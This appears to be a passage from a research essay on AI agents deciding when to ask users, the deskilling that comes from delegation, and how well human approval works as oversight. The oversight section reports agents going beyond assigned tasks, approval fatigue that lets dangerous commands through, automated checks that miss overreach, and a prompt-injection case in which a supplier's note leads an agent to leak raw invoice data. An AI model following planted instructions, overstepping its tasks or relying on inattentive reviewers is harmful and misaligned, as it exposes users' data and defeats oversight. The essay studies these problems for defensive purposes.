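The benefit doesn't affect the threshold for acting, because if she wants the task done, she gets it whether or not the agent asks first. Not asking only saves the trouble of the question. The threshold does depend on how bad a mistake would be. If she could undo an unwanted reconciliation with a click, so that the harm was 5 instead of 40, the threshold would fall from 0.975 to 0.8 and the agent could go ahead. It should still ask before sending something it can't take back, such as an email to a professor.

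Questions are more disruptive when someone is busy. If the accountant is on the phone and the disruption of a question is rated 5, the agent should ask only when p is between 0.5 and 0.875, so it would leave the expense query alone for now. Horvitz also accounted for this in LookOut. He recorded how long people spent on an email before they opened the calendar, found that they needed more time for longer messages, and had LookOut wait longer before offering help with those.

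The rule works well only if its numbers are accurate. Horvitz let users set the values of the outcomes or the two thresholds themselves, but few people could say how many questions would be as bad as one unwanted letter. The rule also depends heavily on people answering the agent's questions carefully. If the accountant approved more than about one in seven of the expense queries she would rather have handled herself, the agent would do better to leave those queries alone than to ask.

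### Whether current agents ask well

Recent tests suggest that agents are better at following explicit instructions about when to ask than at noticing for themselves that they need to. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated a computer for simulated users with different habits. When the user asked to review an action first, the agents asked a question in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm, compared with 16% when the user told them to go ahead. So if the accountant says she wants to see each letter before it goes out, a current agent will usually comply, but 78% is too low for letters that accuse people of padding their expenses.

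The agents were worse at filling in what users had left out. In tasks that involved finding information, where users omitted the most, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked for clarification in more than 5% of runs, at 23.0% and 11.8%. Of the 609 questions all the agents asked, 24% were about something the user had omitted, 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest had nothing to do with the user's requirements. After agents asked about an omitted requirement, they met it in 10 of 33 cases in the information tasks and 14 of 20 in tasks that involved taking an action.

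*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, found a similar weakness. The agents' questions were almost always clear and easy to answer, but the agents often failed to recognise that they needed to ask. They also sometimes left the user to look up options that were already on the screen. Developers therefore have more to gain from teaching agents when to ask than from improving how they word their questions.

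People also differ in how they want to be asked. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents trained for simulated users with different rules about questions. One user would answer only at the beginning of a task, another wanted the agent to try first and ask only if it was stuck, and a third wanted no questions at all. In terms of Horvitz's rule, these users differ in how much a question bothers them, and this can change during the job. The accountant, for example, might happily answer ten questions on the first of the month and none on the last. An agent should learn early how a person wants to be asked, because that affects how it can learn everything else.

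### Assigning work by accuracy alone

Machine learning researchers have another way to divide work, called learning to defer, that doesn't require anyone's preferences. For each item, the system estimates its own chance of being right and the person's, and passes the item to the person if theirs is higher. The image classifier that passed difficult photographs to people worked similarly. Feng and colleagues suggest that future versions of systems like Cocoa could use such methods.

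Suppose the accountant is right about 90% of odd expenses and the agent about 80%. A system that learns to defer will give her all of them, whether or not she likes the work. If the agent is better at matching entries, the system will give it all the matching. This applies the comparison rule from the Fitts list to one item at a time. Nargund and colleagues object that systems that divide work by confidence or inferred ability may not divide it the way people want, and so may cause friction or loss of trust.

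Their chess players also show the opposite danger, that people may choose roles for themselves that don't produce the best results. An agent can use estimates of accuracy without basing the division on them alone. It could tell the accountant that she catches more false expense claims than it does, and let her decide whether the difference is worth an hour of her time. Or it could add expected accuracy to the choice model as a fourth feature and learn how much weight she gives it. If her client would bear the cost of the errors, her firm may reasonably set a minimum accuracy and let her choose among the arrangements that meet it.

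### Keeping a record she can read and change

An agent that forgets her answers will have to ask again every month. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of research on personalisation, concludes that agents acting on someone's behalf need a more persistent picture of the person than chatbots do. Remembering an answer also makes a question more valuable. At 0.07, the client letter wasn't worth asking about once. But if one answer would hold for twelve months of letters, the expected value of asking is:

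(12 × 10 × 0.07) − 1 = 7.4

That is well above zero, so the agent should ask about the letters once and write down the answer.

It should write it somewhere she can see. Pochampally and colleagues compare a person's delegation policy to a program that the agent runs, and argue that users currently have no proper way to write or inspect it. They can only watch the agent and react, which was too late for the students whose agent had already emailed a professor. A set of weights inside a model would be no help to her either. An entry in plain language might look like this:

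| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Letters that question an expense |
| Division | Agent drafts, accountant edits and sends |
| Source | Her answer to a question on 3 March |
| Reason | Agent sometimes names the wrong employee |
| Default at the time | Agent asks before sending |
| Review | After any update to the agent, or in a year |

An entry's source matters because an answer she gave after seeing examples is better evidence than a guess based on her clicks. The agent can use the reason to judge when the entry may be out of date. To help her check a rule, the agent could apply it to last month's work and show her which letters it would have sent without her. She may find it easier to spot a letter she would have wanted to see than to judge the rule in the abstract.

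Tests of memory are only beginning to cover this sort of use. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) follows 60 simulated users through 60 sessions each to see whether a system learns their preferences, but the preferences concern the style of answers to mathematics and programming problems. People also change their minds, sometimes halfway through a job. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on users who add to, revise or withdraw a request after the agent has started. This is difficult because the agent's earlier actions have already changed something. If the agent has sent four letters when the accountant decides to write them herself, it has to stop, tell her which four went out and ask what she wants to do about them.

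The agent could also revise the record when her behaviour doesn't fit it, but should be more cautious about giving itself work than about handing work back. In the example above, doing a task she wanted to keep loses 40, while leaving one she wanted done loses only 10. If she rewrites three drafts in a row, the agent can immediately start showing her more of them and tell her that it has. If she approves thirty in a row without changes, it should ask before it starts sending them by itself.

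## What delegation does to skill

All of these methods assume that the accountant stays the same while the agent learns about her. But the work she hands over also gives her practice, and without it she may become slower and less accurate. A trainee who starts out with an agent may never become good at the work. Both are forms of deskilling, which matters for elicitation because an agent that learns from the accountant's choices could mistake a loss of skill for a change in what she wants.

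### Less practice and harder cases

The classic argument about deskilling concerns people who watch over automated industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, and has to take over when the automation fails.
2. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand get worse at it. After enough time spent only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner.
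3. Their understanding of the plant fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens.
4. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than an ordinary day.

Automation gives the hardest work to people who have had little recent practice. Bainbridge adds that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The first operators who monitored automated plants could rely on what they had learned by running plants manually, but their successors could not be expected to have that experience.

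Suppose the agent matches 497 of a client's 500 entries and passes the other three to the accountant. Those three are probably the hardest, and she sees them without the ordinary entries that would show her what is normal for this client. Even if her skill is intact, she has to catch up on the client's books before she can handle them. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

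The argument that delegation erodes skills is convincing, but it doesn't establish how quickly people lose them or which they lose first.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots are a good group to study because they learned to fly by hand before spending years with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different systems switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, but only two said they ever practised with all the main flying aids off.

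The 16 pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well. Flying an arrival without the autopilot or the display that shows pilots how to steer, they strayed off course on only one of 48 assignments. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer, which normally keeps track of where the aircraft is and what comes next. All of them had trained thoroughly in this kind of navigation, but none had kept practicing it. Seven misplaced the point at which they should break off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

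Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment with a similar result. Pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly. This is bad news for the accountant, since nearly all the work an agent could take over from her is cognitive.

Pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight more often made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that people may keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But inattentive pilots may simply be worse navigators. Nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they started using flight computers, so we can't tell from the study how much skill any of them had lost.

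### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI compares the same professionals before and after they began using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. After its introduction, the software was on for some days and off for others.

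The researchers looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 very experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

However, nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload could explain the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The two centres that started with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which can happen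 by chance if they had just had an unusually good three months.

The colonoscopies that used AI make the result even harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% they had achieved alone. Perhaps their skill fell and the software made up half the loss. Or perhaps a change in workload or patients lowered both rates, and the software added three points to a rate that would have been low that winter anyway.

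A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Phase | Experienced doctors | Inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
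| Before AI | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| After removing AI | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced doctors did better with the software but, after adjustment for differences between doctors, kept essentially none of the gain.

The two studies may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it once doctors no longer had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less able, which is much easier to reverse. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software, since it didn't raise their detection rate, and so lost no practice.

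There is little evidence so far that AI makes experienced professionals worse at their jobs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

### Skills people never acquire

Novices who delegate work to an AI can fail to learn how to do it themselves. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that this is called "never-skilling". The evidence for it is stronger than the evidence that experienced workers lose skills, mainly because a randomised experiment is easier to run over an hour of learning than over a career.

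Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that used an unfamiliar Python library. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 standard deviations), and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

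The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think much of the learning came from dealing with these errors. For a trainee accountant, the equivalent would be spending an afternoon looking for a missing £90, which is also the work she would most like to delegate.

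*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students and found that those with AI wrote better code but remembered less about it when the session ended. The gap in recall was the same 48 hours later, so the students with AI had evidently learned less in the first place rather than forgotten it sooner. They had also spent about half as long on one of the tasks, so some of the gap may come from time spent rather than from AI itself.

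Other results are less discouraging. *It's Complicated* (2026) describes a controlled study of 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, in which an AI code generator helped during practice and made no significant difference to correctness on tests taken immediately and a week later. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled the research on programming and found significant learning gains only in studies that let students keep the AI during the test. Failing to find a significant gain in the other studies is a weaker result than finding harm.

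AI can also affect skills that people already have, at least briefly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments. In the largest, 585 adults who had passed a short test worked on fraction problems, and some of these adults had an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had started with the assistant solved 71%, compared with 77% for the others. The others may have warmed up on the earlier problems, or people who had just lost their assistant may not have felt like trying, especially as nobody paid them for correct answers. Either explanation is more likely than people forgetting fractions during a 15-minute session.

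### How lost skill changes what people delegate

When the accountant decides whether to hand over the matching, she can see the three hours she will save much more easily than what she learns from doing it herself. If an agent asks how much she enjoys the task, she will say not much, and the practice she gets from it won't come up.

Both groups in Shen and Tamkin's experiment enjoyed the tasks, so asking about enjoyment wouldn't have revealed the problem there either. But the programmers with AI rated their own learning lower, and some said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. People can apparently notice what they have missed if asked, though these programmers had just taken a quiz that made it obvious.

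Once skill starts to fall, the reasons for delegating get stronger. The choice model in the previous section can illustrate this with invented numbers. It gave the accountant a 0.43 probability of delegating an expense query that would take her an hour. Suppose she delegates that share of her queries, and that lack of practice slows her down. If she delegated everything, a query would take her an extra hour after each quarter, and if she delegates less, the increase is proportionally smaller. Her enjoyment, the stakes and the weights she gives them never change:

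V = hours saved − 0.5 − 0.8

| Quarter | Hours saved per query | V | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.30 | 43% |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.66 | 66% |
| 4 | 2.62 | 1.32 | 79% |
| 5 | 3.40 | 2.10 | 89% |

In a year she goes from keeping most of the queries to keeping about one in nine, though her tastes haven't changed. If she had continued to delegate 43% of them, a query would take her 2.7 hours by the fifth quarter instead of 3.4. So most of the slowdown comes from the original decision to delegate, and the feedback adds to it.

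An agent that learned only from her choices would conclude that she had grown to like delegating queries. It might also stop asking her. If it only drafted queries, so that an unwanted one meant a loss of 5 for her, the rule from the previous section would let it act without asking once the probability that she would delegate exceeded 0.8, which happens in the fifth quarter. Her behaviour would then provide no further evidence that she had ever wanted to do the work.

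Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analyse a similar loop mathematically, but let practice rebuild skill. They measure skill, s, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance, and write p for the share of tasks a person delegates. If p never changes, skill settles at:

s = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + dp)

Here d is how strongly skill decays when the person delegates. With d = 2, someone who always delegates 20% of the work ends up with a skill of 0.67, and someone who always delegates half ends up with 0.33.

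If people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do, and less whenever it does worse, nearly everyone drifts to one of two extremes, either full skill with no delegation or no skill with total delegation. Which one they reach depends on where they start, so two accountants with almost the same skill and habits could end up at opposite extremes. Beginners are at greater risk because even modest delegation can start them drifting toward no skill. A better AI increases the risk for everyone, since more people start out worse than it is.

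Huang and Vishnoi also show that AI can raise someone's performance at first but leave it lower in the long run than if they had never used AI. But their model assumes that a person who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect, while the AI never does. If agents will always do a task better than the accountant, she would lose her skill by delegating it, but her client would still get better books. The model is also deliberately abstract, and Huang and Vishnoi did not fit it to data from real people.

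Nobody has observed the whole loop. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a similar one and acknowledges that no study has followed people long enough to test it. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for a task wanted to automate more of it. The loop would produce this result, but so would ordinary satisfaction with a useful tool.

### Skills worth losing

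Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Shen and Tamkin point out that accounting software let professionals move from raw calculation to finding better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Few accountants today could add a long column of figures as fast as a clerk in 1950, but that skill is now worth little to most clients.

The same reply came up after the Polish study. One expert quoted by Science Media Centre (2025) asked "who cares if more cancer is identified", then gave the counter-argument that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. The reply holds only if doctors with AI find more than doctors used to find alone. In Poland they didn't, although the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

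People could safely lose their skill at addition because calculators almost never get it wrong and nobody needs to take over from them. Matching entries is a less clear case. Agents may well become so reliable at it that a bookkeeper would waste her time keeping up the skill for emergencies. But without the matching she may also get worse at querying expenses, which she may still want to do. Her ability to check the agent's matching also depends on her skill at matching. Before she gives up a skill, she therefore needs to know which of her other skills depend on it.

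People may also want to stay good at something for their own sake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched it to manual control. Bainbridge connects this with the status that skill gives workers and their confidence in knowing they could take over if necessary. The operators divided the work differently when managers were present, so an agent that learned from the day shift would have got their preferences wrong.

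### Keeping some of the practice

The most direct remedy for a fading skill is to use it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls the loss of a skill the learner once had the most straightforward kind of deskilling to treat, since only the practice has to be restored. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. The accountant could reconcile one client a month herself, with the agent's version hidden until she had finished. Comparing the two versions would also give her an up-to-date record of how accurate she and the agent each are.

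Not all practice works, though. The pilots in the 747 simulator who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than those who hadn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who retyped the assistant's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it in. So the accountant should practise on randomly chosen clients, including awkward ones, and work through the problems herself rather than copy out the assistant's answers.

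To schedule any of this, the agent has to know which skills she cares about, and questions about tasks won't tell it. It could ask, "Which of these do you still want to be able to do without me in a year?" Her answer could go into the choice model as a cost of delegating. For the large client's reconciliations, V was 1.7 and the probability of delegating was 0.85. Suppose the practice is worth half an hour to her and two hours to a trainee with otherwise identical tastes:

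accountant: V = 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2, so P(delegate) = 0.77

trainee: V = 1.7 − 2.0 = −0.3, so P(delegate) = 0.43

These numbers are invented too, but they show why an agent shouldn't apply the accountant's settings to her junior. If the accountant says she wants to keep a skill, the agent should stop taking over more of the work when she gets slower at it. It could tell her that queries now take her twice as long as they did in January and ask whether she would like to do more of them.

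However, a trainee may misjudge how much practice is worth because she doesn't yet know which skills she will need. Her firm benefits from finishing the month-end sooner, but it will also need senior accountants in ten years, so it has a reason to insist on some manual work. Tomašev and colleagues propose systems that track what junior staff can do and give them tasks at the edge of their ability. These systems would deliberately give people some work that the agent would do better.

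People may also be able to learn while using AI, depending on how they use it. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had the assistant and sorted them into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
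| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The top three groups learned far more, and the seven people who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But the groups are tiny, and because people chose their own way of working, those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more curious to begin with.

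Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern among more people. Those who said they had mainly used the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had solved and skipped similar numbers of problems on the initial test, which makes an earlier difference in ability or motivation less likely, but people still chose how to use the AI. Liu and colleagues also summarise better evidence, from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues. High school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

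All of these people used a chat assistant that they had to keep prompting, and each prompt was a chance to ask for an explanation. An agent that closes the month's books by itself offers few such chances. Shen and Tamkin expect people to lose more learning with agents for this reason, though they did not test one. If the accountant has said she wants to stay good at querying expenses, her agent could show her the receipts and ask which look odd before it shows her its own list.

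## What delegation does to oversight

Suppose the accountant lets the agent write every client letter but insists on approving each one. Oversight means checking the agent's work with the power to stop or correct it. The approval prompt gives her that power by making the agent wait, but it doesn't ensure that she checks the letter. Checking is extra work. She has to look up the expense that a letter questions, know the client's staff well enough to notice a wrong name, and be willing to hold up the job. If she has stopped handling expenses herself, she may also have lost some of the skill this takes.

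### Why people stop checking

Automation complacency means paying too little attention to a machine's work because the machine is usually right. Complacent people notice fewer of its faults than they would if they were doing the task by hand. For example, the accountant might skim a letter and miss that it has the wrong name. Automation bias is a related tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, as when the accountant sends the letter even though the receipt in front of her shows a different name.

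Complacency isn't simply laziness. Suppose one letter in 200 names the wrong employee, and reading a letter properly takes three minutes. To find one mistake, she would have to read for ten hours:

200 × 3 minutes = 600 minutes

Whether reading the letters is worthwhile depends on how much harm the mistake does. But nearly every letter she reads will be fine, so reading them will feel like a waste of time.

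A better agent makes this worse, and her inattention can cancel out much of the improvement. Suppose the agent gets 5% of letters wrong and she catches 80% of those. The share of letters that go out with a mistake is:

5% × 20% = 1%

Then an update cuts the agent's error rate to 1%, and she relaxes and catches only 10% of the mistakes:

1% × 90% = 0.9%

The agent makes a fifth as many mistakes as before, but almost as many reach the client.

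The lumberjack effect is a similar trade-off, in which people perform better with more automation while it works but worse when it fails. In their 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and people's performance. The average was 0.51 in routine conditions and −0.34 when the automation failed and people had to take over.

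The trade-off looked much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the averages were 0.68 and −0.90. For the accountant, this is the difference between an agent that lists the odd expenses and one that decides which to query. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people keep better track of the situation when they choose the actions themselves.

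But only two of those six experiments supplied a figure for breakdowns, so −0.90 is weak evidence of a sharp boundary. A complete breakdown is also easy to notice, whereas an agent that accuses the wrong employee looks exactly like one that is working properly.

### What people approve and what they stop

Agents that ask permission for each action can make people complacent. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

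People who read every request may still have a high approval rate. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Careful reviewers differ from careless ones in how they respond to requests they should refuse.

To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, its automated check, which blocked 937 (89%). The published totals imply the following breakdown:

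| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that got past the automated check. Using both would therefore have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the automated check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation. Some of the drop could also come from differences between testers, if those who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50.

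The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. Someone responsible for a client's ledger would probably be more careful. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits if people interrupt it less. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, so the 13.6% refusal rate is hard to dismiss entirely.

People did better in two other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests,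 half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Study | Bad requests | Share people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The requests differed too much for an exact comparison, but how often they were bad probably mattered. People who see a bad request every minute or so have a reason to keep looking. An accountant whose agent makes one mistake in 200 letters is more like Anthropic's testers.

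Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't the rates of harm in ordinary use.

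### A new default and two ways to read it

Anthropic cited these results when it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Users who had never chosen a mode were notified, and those who had chosen a different default might be asked once whether they wanted to switch. Nothing changed for people who had pinned a setting or whose administrator had set one. Anyone on the new default can switch back unless an administrator prevents it. The agent also returns to manual approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

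One could see the change as catching up with what people already did. Besides approving nearly everything, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Auto-approval was more common among experienced users. An automated check adds protection for someone who had turned off every check.

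The change can also be seen as settling a division of work that many users had never considered. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved requests by default. But 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask every time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadlines, so developers shouldn't treat them as a stable preference.

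People who turned off the prompts often had few alternatives. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they have little or no control over. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had allowed actions without prompts, accepting the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

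Both views are partly right. Users' behaviour is good evidence that they wanted fewer prompts, but not of who they wanted to make the decisions instead. The new default is probably safer for people who were approving everything without reading it. In an earlier post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and reported that the check had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped.

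In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check detected the danger but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for permission. An automated check therefore doesn't remove the need to find out what people want. Anthropic would have learned more about that by asking its one-time question of users who had never chosen a mode, instead of those who already had.

### Ask about plans, and ask rarely

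People rejected 39% of plans but 3% of prompts, which suggests that they engage more when an agent asks about the whole job. A plan covers decisions the accountant knows how to judge, such as which expenses to query and when to write to the client. A prompt to run a script or send a file may mean little to her. This also fits the earlier finding that Claude Code users made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution to the agent.

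The two rates measure different things, however. Someone who rejects a plan may only want to change one step, while a refused command usually has something wrong with it. So the 39% shows that people often have views about plans, but not that they would notice a danger hidden in one.

A prompt to approve a single action can also leave out the information that would show the action is wrong. Hossain and colleagues give an example close to our accountant's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to object unless they know how the agent made the file.

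The volunteers in the experiment used one of four approval screens, which showed increasing amounts of information. They approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, and 32.5% with the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. They approved 24.2% with the last screen, which held the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence, stating for example that the attachment contained material from the raw rows.

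Each screen had only 20 volunteers, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The better screens also took longer. The median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence shown and 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt. An agent could reasonably ask the accountant for half a minute a few times a day, but not a few hundred times.

Asking about everything may even be less safe than asking about a few things, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, because reviewers tire. The results from Anthropic's testers give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose that an agent that asks about everything reaches a dangerous action after more than 50 prompts, when a person stops 5% of such actions. An agent that asks only about actions its filter picks out reaches the person while they are fresh and stop 17%. If the filter picks out a share f of the dangerous actions, asking rarely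 catches more when:

17% × f > 5%

f > 0.29

On these figures, even a filter that missed two thirds of the dangerous actions would do slightly better than asking about every action. This assumes that the number of prompts caused the drop in refusals. If it did, each question does more harm than the interruption counted in Horvitz's rule, because it can also make people answer the next one less carefully.

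Letting people write their own rules doesn't solve the problem if most of those rules require the agent to ask. One group in Yan's experiment set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions that went beyond the tasks, they approved 67%, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on every action individually. Overall, they blocked about 40% of such actions, compared with 60% in the other group. Both groups reported feeling highly in control.

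The comparison has weaknesses. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, and they saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask". But the result fits the story of the accountant who asks to approve each letter and then doesn't read them. She has said the agent should ask, but she still has to decide what would make her say no.

When it presents its plan, an agent could list the expenses it intends to query and ask whether any employee should never receive a query without her reading it first. If she rules something out, the agent should also find out how far the ban extends. After one programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users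 distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

Users need to check an agent's work even after approving its plan, since agents sometimes depart from plans and mistakes can appear only once the work is under way. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents run from start to finish and let users inspect only the result. Salerno and colleagues report that the study's 48 participants preferred to confirm the work at intermediate points. For the month-end, the accountant could approve the plan, look at the list of proposed queries, and read any letter that accuses someone before it goes out. The agent could do the rest under an automated check, and she could read a few routine letters at random.

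### When a person's preference shouldn't be final

If the agent deletes the accountant's own notes because she told it never to ask, the loss is mostly hers. But if it sends a letter that wrongly accuses an employee, it harms someone who never agreed to how she and the agent divided the work, and who may not know that nobody read the letter before it went out. The accountant's preference for fewer checks should carry much less weight in a case like this, especially because an apology may not undo the damage.

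Her firm could therefore require a check on those letters whatever she prefers, but it should be a check that works, whether or not a human does it. If she turned off the automated check to approve everything herself, and was no more attentive than Anthropic's testers, her extra control would leave the employee worse off. The firm could measure how attentive she is by using the testers' method. It would tell staff about the practice, then occasionally plant a known mistake in a draft that can't be sent. If she missed most of the planted mistakes, the firm shouldn't trust a letter because she approved it.

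There are still good reasons to require human review even where an automated check catches more errors. Someone has to answer for the decision, hear the employee's complaint and be able to reverse the outcome. An automated check may also miss the same errors as the agent, particularly if the same company built both. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. A firm can use both automated and human checks, as long as it doesn't count approvals given without reading the request as human review.

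The law sometimes limits the choice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that only reconciles accounts would probably fall outside these categories, but it could fall inside them if the accountant's firm used it to screen job applicants.

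The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to do this must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

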